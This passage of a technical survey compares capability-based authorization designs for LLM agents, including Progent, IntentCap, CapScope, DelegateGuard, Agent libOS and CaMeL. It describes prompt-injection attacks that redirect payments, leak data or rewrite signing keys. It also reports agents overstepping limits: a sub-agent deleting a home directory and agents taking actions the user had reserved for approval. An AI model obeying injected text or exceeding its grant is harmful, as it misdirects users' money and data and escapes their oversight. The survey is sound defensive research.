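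In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the policy and ordinary code controls how it changes. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. The broker applies the "forbid" rules first and refuses any call that matches no rule.

As the agent works, the model may propose a new policy P′ to replace the current policy P. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. The change is a narrowing if:

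A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

When a policy changes, Progent checks whether the old policy already permitted every call that the new one permits. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to check this for every possible argument. If the change passes, it is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change counts as a widening and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals.

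Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent find that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages, which is a widening. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name, and Progent accepts this narrowing at once. Another email contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox. If the model follows it and proposes adding the email-sending tool, the solver reports another widening.

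The useful widening and the malicious one both come from emails, and the solver can't distinguish them. It can only ensure that neither takes effect silently, so the approver has to decide which to accept.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. These runs simulated a careless user by automatically approving every widening of the policy, so the rule against silent widening contributed nothing to the results, which depended on the model writing good policies. Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which lowered the rate to 2.5% without any updates.

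Refusing every widening reduced the attack rate further, and manual review reduced it to zero. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any malicious address, so zero is the rate a nearly perfect reviewer could achieve. Only 6% of the updates were widenings, so the reviewer would have few to check.

Progent also lets an organization set a generic policy that stays fixed for every task. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the generic one, but their algorithm passes any call the generic policy doesn't mention to the model-written policy, which may allow it. Only explicit prohibitions are sure to hold, so an operator who wants a firm limit has to write "forbid" rules for every call outside it.

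### Giving each field one permitted source

Progent's rules restrict what value an argument may have, but not where the value came from. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, make a value's origin part of the grant. Their system, IntentCap, assembles a short-lived grant, called a lease, from four sources. Only the source assigned to a field in the lease may fill it.

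| Source | What it may supply | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Goal, chosen objects, destinations, approvals | Invoice 2031, Northgate, £480 |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Check the invoice, pay it, record it |
| Tool descriptions | The available function and its parameters | The payment tool's arguments |
| Tool results and files | Observed values | The invoice date, for the accounts |

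A model proposes the lease and, for a protected field such as the recipient, identifies the passage it copied the value from. Ordinary code checks that the passage belongs to the right source and that the lease stays within what the user authorized. The model may remove a destination or shorten the lease's lifetime, but it can't add a destination. If the PDF contains an instruction to pay another account, the code rejects a lease for that account because its number isn't in the user's request.

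The same check also catches accidental errors. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that extracts tables from PDFs and then files an issue in a code repository the user has named. If a script merges all the extracted text, the agent might mistake a table heading for the repository's name.

Requiring a copied value can be inconvenient. If a user pastes a supplier's email into the request, IntentCap can't reliably determine who wrote which part, so it doesn't let the pasted text fill fields such as the recipient. The user has to name the recipient separately.

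IntentCap accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from four benchmarks, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in another test. When Zheng and colleagues merged the four sources into one trusted context, the checker accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. Merging only two sources produced errors in 43% to 50% of cases, depending on the pair. Because these tests replayed recorded events, they don't show how IntentCap would perform against attackers who try to pass off their text as the user's. Zheng and colleagues leave that question to future work.

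### A grant for one hashed action

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify a grant at the exact end of the range. Their profile, EBL-Core, is a set of requirements that different brokers could implement. It applies to a single action x in which every relevant value is already fixed. The action's identity is:

id(x) = Commit(Canon(x))

Canon gives the action's standard form and Commit the fingerprint of that form, much as in SUDP.

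In their worked example, a company's treasury authorizes a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, to a recipient called beneficiary-alice. The agent turns this into a specific transfer of 7,500 USDC with a fee of at most 25. The broker allows it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The transfer stays within the original request.
- The root policy permits it, here by allowing up to 10,000 USDC.
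- The operational policy permits it, here by allowing up to 9,000 USDC. This policy can add restrictions to the root policy but can't remove any.
- Valid evidence shows that the recipient is on the approved list, that the account holds enough money and that enough people have approved the transfer.

Missing, expired, unknown or conflicting evidence leads to a refusal. After an approval, the broker records the decision and its conditions, and a separate step issues a single-use grant. No money moves until the agent uses the grant. The broker then checks the fingerprint and the conditions again, marks the grant as consumed and makes the transfer, all in one indivisible step. If an injection has changed the recipient to beneficiary-bob, the fingerprint no longer matches.

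Wu and colleagues' sample implementation gave the expected result in 34 fixed test cases and 15 checks of the grant's life cycle. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant succeeded. These results show that software can implement the rules for one kind of transfer, with grants held in memory. The program that makes decisions and the one that verifies them share code for standard forms and fingerprints, so these tests could miss a mistake in that code.

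A grant this exact is easily invalidated because it also commits to the surrounding facts, which in the example include the account's balance and the ledger's version. If another payment leaves the account first, those facts change and the treasury needs a new decision, even if plenty of money remains.

### Approval as a new mint

When a task needs something outside the grant, a person can approve it. The approval gives the agent a right it did not have, so it counts as a new mint under the Mint rule. It is only as trustworthy as the information the person relied on. In EBL-Core, an approval is evidence about one exact action and grants nothing by itself.

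Many products attach approvals to something broader than one exact action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the agent framework LangChain and ChatGPT Actions tie approval to a tool rather than the literal command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve either one action or more for the whole session. In the invoice task, approving the payment tool for the session would replace the exact grant with a broad one.

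NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that approving an action once and then letting it run repeatedly is inadequate. It recommends fresh approval for every action that breaks the sandbox's limits, such as a new network connection. It also says some actions should be blocked even if the user approves them. For example, an agent should never be able to change its own configuration files. This sets a fixed limit on the rights users can grant while the agent runs.

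An approval request can name the exact action and still mislead the user. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An injection gets the agent to put the individual invoice entries in report.csv instead. The agent then asks for approval to send the auditor that file. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

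The proposed remedy is a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction and lists the tool, file and recipient as recorded by trusted software, not as described by the agent. The prompt also explains in one sentence the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, with links to the supporting records. The approval covers only the arguments the user reviewed, and any change to them triggers another check.

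Hossain and colleagues compared this prompt with three others. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each prompt, each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
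| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of organizing it is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest prompts. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of requests are attacks, so people may be less alert than these volunteers were.

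The consequence prompt also relies on software to trace where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a user would get no warning about the rest.

People may also stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted without any prompt, since some users switch prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code that file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so a tool that infers the user's preferences from them could get those preferences wrong.

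None of this measures how quickly judgment declines as prompts accumulate. In Yan's study, the people who answered the most prompts, 18 each, also blocked the most overreach. But 18 prompts may be too few to show what happens when someone answers hundreds in a working day.

### Withdrawing a right after use

Even an exact right becomes excessive once the agent has finished with it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a broker that withdraws a coding agent's temporary rights when a subtask ends. Suppose an agent must add a timeout setting to src/api.py and carry it over to src/serialization.py. A contract written before the run lets the agent edit the first file and run its tests, and lists the second as available on request. When the agent requests the second file, Portico checks the contract and issues handles to read and write the file.

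Once the tests pass, Portico removes those handles and rejects any attempt to reuse them. The agent may remember the file's name, but knowing the name gives it no right to the file. Only trusted events, such as a test that Portico started or a decision by an authenticated person, can end or renew a grant, so the agent's writing that the subtask is complete has no effect. The contract lists every right the agent could request. Because this list is fixed at the start, the agent can gain rights during the task but none beyond those listed.

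Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Portico refused all 10 attempts to reread a file after its grant had ended and all six forbidden writes through old write handles. The other version allowed every one. These results follow almost directly from the design. They confirm that withdrawal works, but they don't show how often an attacker would benefit from a leftover right.

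Withdrawing rights can also keep agents from finishing their tasks. In 42 combinations of models and tasks on real code repositories, agents finished the task in 31 with Portico and in all 42 when rights lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a grant too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models didn't request a new grant when they needed one.

### Too narrow or too wide

Another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments compares narrow and wide grants directly, using 37 coding tasks with five runs each.

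| Rights | Runs completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed narrow grant | 21% | 100% |
| The narrow grant plus rights on request | 87% | 100% |
| A fixed general allowlist | 97% | 92% |

The same contract determined what Portico permitted and what counted as a violation, so the perfect scores show only that Portico enforced the contract, not whether the contract was right. The allowlist looks fairly safe here because few of these tasks tempted the agent to go beyond the contract. In another set of tasks that used forbidden resources as lures, agents using the allowlist broke the contract in 82% of runs.

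Narrow grants can also weaken security. When the broker refuses a call that the task needs, the user usually gets an approval request, and participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved between a quarter and a half of the unsafe ones. A grant that causes many requests gives an attacker more chances to get a tired user to approve an unsafe one. Model-written policies have this problem too. In the AgentCap comparison, Progent blocked legitimate calls with values the model hadn't anticipated.

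How broad a grant should be therefore depends on how much harm the operation could do. NVIDIA recommends letting a coding agent read and write freely in its own workspace, apart from configuration files, and asking the user about unusual actions elsewhere. In the invoice task, the agent could have broad permission to read invoices and a bounded or exact grant for the payment. If Northgate's corrected bill came to £510, even the bounded grant would stop the payment, and the user would have to check the new amount with the supplier. A broad payment grant would avoid that interruption but could let a single injection empty the account.

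## Sub-agents, and agents that change after the grant

A task that needs broad rights overall may need only narrow ones at each step. Many harnesses already divide tasks among sub-agents, each with its own context, so they can divide the rights in the same way. In the signing-key example, one sub-agent could read the malicious test output and another could edit source files.

### A runner and a patcher

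Suppose the main agent, called the orchestrator, asks one sub-agent (the runner) to run the failing login tests and another (the patcher) to repair the code. The ceiling still contains c₁, c₂ and c₃, which allow reading the project, writing under src/ and running pytest. Using the Derive rule, the harness gives the runner only c₃ and a narrower version of c₁:

c₁′ = Cap[Read, the path is under tests/]

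The patcher receives c₂ and permission to read the project. The runner runs pytest, reads the attacker's note and proposes writing the new key to src/auth/keys.py. The harness refuses because the runner has no write capability. The patcher can still fix the bug.

A single policy for both agents can't achieve this. If N_r and N_p are the capabilities that the runner and the patcher need, a shared policy must contain N_r ∪ N_p. The patcher needs permission to write under src/, so the runner gets it too. Removing that permission would stop the attack, but the patcher could no longer make the repair.

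The attacker has other ways to change the key. The runner may report the note to the orchestrator, which might pass the instruction on to the patcher. Pytest also executes the malicious test, so without a sandbox the test could overwrite the key directly.

### The CapScope experiment

Bouras and colleagues tested this division of rights on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. Each repair involved an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher, and a verifier that reran the tests. The injected text contained an instruction to do something normal in other maintenance work, such as running a project utility or writing to a project file. The repair didn't need this action, which left a marker on disk if it took effect.

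The injection appeared in one of five places: the README, an instruction file called AGENTS.md, a skill file (reusable instructions for agents), a source comment or the test output. There were four kinds of authorization and three trials of each combination, for a total of 300 runs, 75 for each kind.

| Authorization | Runs in which the injected action took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
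|---|---|---|---|
| All the account's rights | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate rights for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list forbade well-known dangerous actions, such as reading password files or running curl. It made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary project work. The shared policy removed rights that the repair didn't need, but every agent kept all the remaining rights. With CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 runs, so the improvement came from the checks and not from a more resistant model.

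All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute them to two problems with grants. Some grants were wider than the subtask required, for example covering a directory instead of one file. In other cases, the injected text influenced the subtask that the orchestrator wrote, and the sub-agent then received a capability the attacker wanted. The harness can contribute to this when it fills in rights that a sub-agent's role normally needs. In both cases the grants stay within the ceiling, so the non-amplification theorem doesn't rule them out.

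An orchestrator with few rights of its own can therefore still be a valuable target. The injections in this experiment were direct requests for the harmful action. An attacker who knew how CapScope worked could instead try to get the orchestrator to give the runner write access, and might succeed more often.

CapScope took more than twice as long as running without limits. Its median time was 208 seconds, but five runs reached the 15-minute cutoff and raised the mean. In 27 of the 34 runs where the model proposed the injected action, it tried again after a refusal, which used extra model calls. Creating sub-agents and writing their grants may also have added time, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

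Seven repairs failed with CapScope. In two, the initial policy lacked permission to edit source files. In two others, the runner proposed the right fix but the workflow never passed it to the patcher. The remaining three had passing tests at the end but ran out of time.

The difference between 33 and 3 successful attacks is too large to be due to chance. However, every run used the same model, qwen3.5-flash, on a project with a single bug. A large refactoring would need more files and more handoffs, so the initial policy would probably omit needed rights more often.

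### How limits disappear between agents

Delegation can also cause harm without an attacker. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI found that an agent had full access to the file system, which the request had not authorized.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this incident and tests how well agents pass on a user's limits. Each of its 600 office tasks includes actions that the user has reserved for later approval. For example, an agent may draft a referral letter but not fax it until the user approves, even though it has a fax tool. The tasks involve no injections or malicious agents.

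A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. When the same models worked as supervisors and sub-agents, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The number of agents and handoffs also grew with each level, so the increase can't be attributed to depth alone. The much lower rate for single agents suggests that the handoffs are responsible, and a supervisor may be passing on the goal without the restriction.

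In a capability system, the harness stores limits outside the messages, so a limit still applies if the sentence stating it is forgotten. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing authority at each handoff as a design idea that a few early sources share, but not yet a settled consensus.

### Narrowing a grant along a chain

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) defines when one grant is narrower than another. Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to summarize a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a worker. A malicious clause in the contract instructs the agent to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address.

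A grant in DelegateGuard names its holder, much as AgentCap's tokens do, and limits five other things:

| Dimension | Orchestrator | Formatter | Rule for the child grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarize the contract | Format the summary | The same purpose or part of it |
| Data labels | Confidential contract | Confidential contract | A subset |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit | A subset |
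| Destinations | Reply to user, internal | Reply to user | A subset |
| Remaining depth | For example, 1 | 0 | Strictly smaller |

If G_c is the child grant and G_p the parent, the monitor (DelegateGuard's broker) permits the delegation only if all of these hold:

purpose(G_c) ≼ purpose(G_p)

labels(G_c) ⊆ labels(G_p)

operations(G_c) ⊆ operations(G_p)

destinations(G_c) ⊆ destinations(G_p)

depth(G_c) < depth(G_p)

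The relation ≼ means that the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or falls under it in a hierarchy of names. All five relations are transitive, so every descendant's grant lies within the original one. Depth falls at every step, so the chain must end.

When the formatter tries to send the covenants to the outside address, the monitor refuses because that address isn't among the formatter's destinations. The formatter also can't create another agent that is allowed to send there. An attacker can declare a false purpose, as with AgentCap's declared intent, but gains little because the limits on data and destinations still apply.

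Before every action, the monitor also checks that nobody has revoked the grant or any of its ancestors. If the user cancels the summary, the formatter loses its rights too. This matters when a queued worker starts after the cancellation.

DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in its basic test and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. Any correct implementation would do the same, because each attack involved a request for something outside the grant. A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which were attempts to misuse rights the agent already had. Three succeeded, all in a code-review task where the agent was allowed to post to a public page.

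A fixed list of allowed destinations let through the same three. But DelegateGuard also stopped five actions taken after a revocation and five that moved the wrong data to an allowed destination, none of which the fixed list stopped. A filter that searched outgoing text for secrets prevented every leak but blocked four of five legitimate transmissions.

The three leaks illustrate a general limit, which Tran-Truong and colleagues prove. A monitor that ignores the content and length of messages can't distinguish a harmless message from a secret one with the same sender, purpose, labels, operation and destination. If it permits the harmless message to a public destination, it must also permit the secret one. Labels didn't help in the code-review attacks because the test let the untrusted worker declare its own labels and omit the confidential one.

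The original grant matters as much as how it is narrowed. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to the original grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded.

### What narrowing costs

If a sub-agent's grant lacks a right that the task needs, none of its descendants can have that right either. For example, if each handoff independently keeps a needed right with probability 0.95, the right survives three handoffs with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. A task that needs several such rights is less likely to keep them all.

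Xu and colleagues measured a large loss of this kind in MasDrift. A defense that passed an increasingly narrow policy down the chain blocked up to 54.5% of required calls and lowered task completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. Another defense, which checked each call against the user's original request, reduced unauthorized actions for all six model configurations and lowered overall completion by only 1.6 points.

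Checking every call against the user's original words worked better than relying on what each supervisor had passed on, but it doesn't replace separate rights for each agent. In the signing-key example, the original request covers source edits, so a check against that request alone might allow the runner to write the key. A harness could apply both checks, allowing a call only if it falls within both the user's request and the sub-agent's role.

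Macaroons are tokens whose holder can add restrictions but never remove them. This prevents a sub-agent from gaining rights, but the underlying difficulty, according to *CAPMAS* (2026), is that macaroons can't determine which rights a request in ordinary language calls for. Muruaga (2026) reports in *Bounded Agents* that carrying restrictions along the chain and checking each request against earlier actions reduced usefulness by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings on AgentDojo.

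### Why a budget must be divided

An orchestrator can give two sub-agents permission to read the same file without increasing what they can access together. But if the orchestrator is allowed to make only one payment and lets each sub-agent make one, together they can make two. A rule that only compares each sub-agent's budget with the orchestrator's would allow this, because neither budget is larger than the orchestrator's.

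Zhang and Zhang use such a rule, requiring each child's budget to be at most its parent's. Their non-amplification theorem limits which effects can happen, not how many times, so it doesn't exclude the second payment. DelegateGuard's grants have no budget at all. To limit the total, the harness has to divide the budget. If a parent starts with b, keeps b₀ and gives its n children b₁ to b_n, then:

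b₀ + b₁ + … + b_n ≤ b

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that agents can overspend a budget even if it was divided correctly. Suppose a coordinator may make two payments and allots one each to agents A and B. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives A's allowance to B, which pays again. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments on a budget of two.

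Their remedy is to keep A's unit out of use until the outcome is certain. At every moment, the units must satisfy this equation:

issued = available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited

Units in transit are moving between agents, and reserved units are set aside for calls not yet sent. Quarantined units belong to calls with unknown outcomes. Committed units were used for completed effects, and forfeited units can't be used again. When A's reply is lost, its unit is quarantined. The coordinator can recover it only with proof from the payment service that the payment did not happen and can't happen later, and a timeout proves neither.

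The same accounting applies when branches rejoin. If two agents send their work to one reviewer and both refer to the same unspent unit, the reviewer receives one unit, not two. If a network failure separates two agents, neither can tell whether the other has used a shared last unit, so each can safely spend only what it received before the failure. An agent that has used its share must stop, even if another has units left.

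Zhu and Wang prove that spending stays within the issued budget under stated conditions, including that every payment passes through the controlled service and that the service enforces a maximum charge. They also checked small cases by computer and ran experiments with simulated crashes. When they deliberately reintroduced the refund after a timeout, the checks found the error.

### What a changing agent can ask for

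A grant may also outlast the version of the agent it was written for. Long-running agents save memories, load skills, write their own tools and restart from checkpoints (saved copies of their state). Each can add to what the agent knows how to request.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime (the software in which agents run) that separates what an agent can request from what it has the right to do. If an agent loads a skill that teaches it to publish software, it can ask to publish, but the runtime refuses unless the agent already has that right. Being able to request more actions does not by itself expand an agent's rights over existing resources or raise the ceiling for its task.

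| Change | What it adds | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a skill | Instructions and visible tools | The usual check on every tool call |
| Writing a tool | New code | The code reaches the runtime only through checked operations |
| Creating a sub-agent | Another agent with its own memory | Rights that the parent explicitly passes on and may narrow |
| Restoring a checkpoint | Earlier state | Current rights, so a revoked right stays revoked |
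| Connecting a service | New remote operations | Separate permission for each operation |

There are narrow exceptions for new resources. An agent that creates a memory object can receive a right to that object, and a trusted software package can receive rights over a new private workspace. Neither exception gives access to anything that already existed.

For each request, the runtime checks six conditions, and all of them must hold:

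OpAdmit = live ∧ capability ∧ ceiling ∧ approval ∧ budget ∧ primitive

The agent must still be running, hold a capability for the operation and stay within any ceiling for the task. A fixed policy or a person must approve the request, and enough budget must remain. Finally, there must be a primitive, a typed operation that identifies the exact resource and checks it just before use. One condition can't make up for another, so the runtime refuses an action for which the agent has no capability even if a person approves it.

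The ceiling limits later grants only if the operator sets it explicitly. Without an explicit ceiling, the runtime records the agent's starting rights but lets the operator grant more later. Agent libOS separately checks where data may go.

### Records and crashes

Agent libOS keeps detailed records of requests, approvals and outcomes, but none of them counts as permission. A log entry may show that a user approved an upload yesterday, but it can't authorize another one today. If it could, an attacker might gain rights by getting false text into a log.

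The records also help after a crash. Like CapLease, the system for repeated payments, the runtime records each action before contacting an outside service. It also sets aside any limited rights the action will use. When it restarts, it treats the action according to what it can establish:

- If it can prove that it never sent the request, it cancels the action and releases the rights.
- If it may have sent the request, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the action automatically.
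- If the service offers a reliable way to look up the result, the runtime can use that to settle an unknown outcome.

CapLease resends an uncertain request under the same idempotency key. Agent libOS is more cautious, so it can leave work unfinished until an operator investigates.

### Tests and limits of Agent libOS

Zhang first tested the runtime with 33 scripted tasks that included attempts to gain rights through skills, generated tools, sub-agents and checkpoints. The runtime completed all 33 safely. None of the 119 effects was unauthorized, and there were no wrongful refusals. A simple wrapper around the tools, without these checks, handled only 13 of the 33 tasks safely.

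Removing individual protections made much less difference. There were two unauthorized effects without the separation between agents' memories, and one without narrowing for copied agents. Removing approval from the operations caused none, so these tests provide little evidence that approval prevents unauthorized effects.

Another test used a real model in 12 runs across four kinds of work, including a customer-service task with an injected instruction. All 12 runs were safe and achieved their goals. The runtime also recovered correctly from crashes at six points.

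The checks worked in the cases tested, but these results aren't enough to estimate a general failure rate, because the scripted tasks had fixed actions and the other runs used one model on a few tasks.

Agent libOS also doesn't isolate programs as strongly as an operating system kernel does. It runs as an ordinary Python program, and any native programs it is allowed to start can act with the rights of the user's account. The runtime can't control what recipients do with the data they receive.

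### When an old grant should lapse

Keeping an agent within its ceiling may not be enough if the agent has changed. Suppose a user lets an agent repair a project, and the operator then switches the agent to a model from another provider. The new model has the same rights, but the user never agreed to give that model those rights.

Zhang and Zhang address this with a transition envelope, a list of the changes that a grant may survive. The grant fixes this list, M, at the start. If λ₁ to λ_t are the kinds of change since then, the grant remains alive only if:

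{λ₁, …, λ_t} ⊆ M

A change outside M suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action lies within the ceiling. A change inside M doesn't raise the ceiling.

Zhang and Zhang describe six classes of change that a broker should watch for:

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction or saved memory | Re-evaluate the agent and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
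| Capability | A new tool or network access | Recalculate its rights, then narrow them or request a new grant |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | Give it only the rights for its subtask |
| Task or phase | Moving from testing to publishing | Require an explicit transition |
| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Track its origin and review it before important actions |
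| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox or approval rule | Stop until an authority outside the agent approves the change |

The classes overlap. For example, if an agent saves a web page's advice as a rule for future work, both its control state and its trust context change. Reading the page just to answer one question might not affect the grant.

A change of phase is the easiest to miss because the agent's model, memory and tools can all stay the same. For example, when a coding agent finishes testing and starts to publish its work, its actions begin to affect other people. Checking only for new tools would not detect this change, but suspending the grant after any change would stop the agent whenever it saved a harmless note.

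Agent libOS applies a limited version of this idea to long-running tasks. An agent can load a skill on its own and continue, but after other changes to its tools, provider or skills, it does not continue automatically until an operator has dealt with them.

An agent that performs well still needs these checks, because passing tests doesn't show that it resists injected instructions. If it can fake the evidence for more rights, it may still gain every right its ceiling allows. A limit below that ceiling is guaranteed only if some step in gaining rights depends on something the agent can't produce, such as a person's approval.

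Changes that are each permitted can also combine to exceed the grant. For example, a new software dependency and a later change to its settings might together open a network connection that neither would open alone. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and leave it as the main open problem. A cautious broker can estimate everything the changed agent might do and stop it if that estimate exceeds the grant, but this will sometimes stop harmless work.

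The envelope also works only if the broker detects each change. A provider might update a model without changing its name, and the broker would keep applying an old grant to a model the user had never evaluated. Zhang and Zhang suggest signed statements from providers as a possible remedy. They have not yet measured how often agents change in ways that matter, or how often harmless changes would force users to reapprove a grant.

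## Data flow and combinations of permitted actions

An agent can stay within its grant at every step and still leak a file. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a customer's record and email the summary to a colleague. The grant lets the agent read the firm's customer folder and send email. The record includes a comment from the customer that contains hidden instructions.

| Call | Why the broker allows it | What happens to the data |
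|---|---|---|
| Read customers/hale.txt | The file is in the customer folder | The hidden instructions enter the context |
| Read customers/prices.txt | This file is in the same folder | Every customer's negotiated prices enter the context |
| Email the prices to the attacker | The grant covers sending email | The prices leave the firm |

The non-amplification theorem holds throughout, because each effect lies within the ceiling. A grant that named the colleague as the only recipient would block the last call, but in many tasks nobody can list the recipients in advance, and a permitted recipient may be the attacker.

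Injected text can also redirect a payment without supplying any of the payment details. Suppose a grant allows one payment of up to £500 to any supplier on the firm's list, and Northgate's invoice has hidden text containing an instruction to pay a different listed supplier, which the attacker controls. The account number comes from the firm's own records, so a check on the source of the value, like AgentCap's, would probably accept it even though the attacker chose which supplier to pay.

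A single call to the right recipient can also leak data if it includes more than the task needs. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked five model configurations to prepare a product offer for a made-up customer. A planted memo claimed that the offer form required the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. The model's instructions restricted the use of this data in 90 sessions, and in 40 of those the model still put some of it in the call. Under the strictest instructions, this happened in 8 of 30 sessions, all of them among the 18 run with the three Claude configurations. The experiment recorded proposed calls without sending them, so it measures what a broker would have to catch.

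### Why a limit on effects doesn't protect a secret

Containment is a property of each run by itself: every effect must lie within the ceiling, B. Noninterference compares runs that differ only in a secret, and requires them to look the same to an observer. Suppose an agent may send an auditor either "approved" or "rejected", and an injection makes it send "approved" exactly when the director's salary is above £100,000. Both messages lie within B. A broker that examines either run finds nothing wrong, yet the auditor learns something about the salary. Containment is therefore the weaker protection for secrets. (It does rule out other harm that noninterference allows. An agent that always deletes every file reveals no secrets.)

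Full noninterference would also forbid much useful work. Dongol's example is an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times, so its replies depend on private data, as the user intended. Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same broker but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart only when the reference agent would also reveal the difference.

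If an email says "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, this is not a leak under relative security, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same thing. If the email also gets the assistant to include a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code. The plan determines which disclosures are permitted, so nobody has to list them, but a plan that discloses too much still passes the test.

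The result also depends on what the attacker can observe. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection makes the agent try to send a secret instead. The broker allows this only if the secret is identical to the approved reply. In that case, the reply goes out one step early, so an attacker who can observe when messages are sent learns that the secret matches the reply.

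### CaMeL's planner, reader and interpreter

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions and tracks where it goes. It builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. Suppose the user writes "pay the attached invoice". CaMeL handles the request as follows:

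1. A planning model sees the request but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the invoice and stores the text in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the invoice and returns the values the program asks for. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others keeps a record of their sources.
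5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, which can refuse the call because of the tags on its arguments.

The program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice-2031.pdf")
amount  = quarantined("total due", invoice)
account = quarantined("account to pay", invoice)
send_money(account, amount)
```

The PDF's contents cannot add a line to this program. If the program contains a condition, they may affect which branch runs, but both branches were in the program before the interpreter opened the file.

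The PDF can still change the values. Hidden text might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, and the Dual LLM pattern alone would then send the money there. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this flaw. CaMeL's tags let the policy for send_money detect that the account number came from the PDF, and then refuse the payment or ask the user.

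In CaMeL, these tags are called "capabilities", but they are not rights to act. Each tag describes a piece of data, and the interpreter, which checks the tag, keeps the right to pay.

### CaMeL's results and later findings

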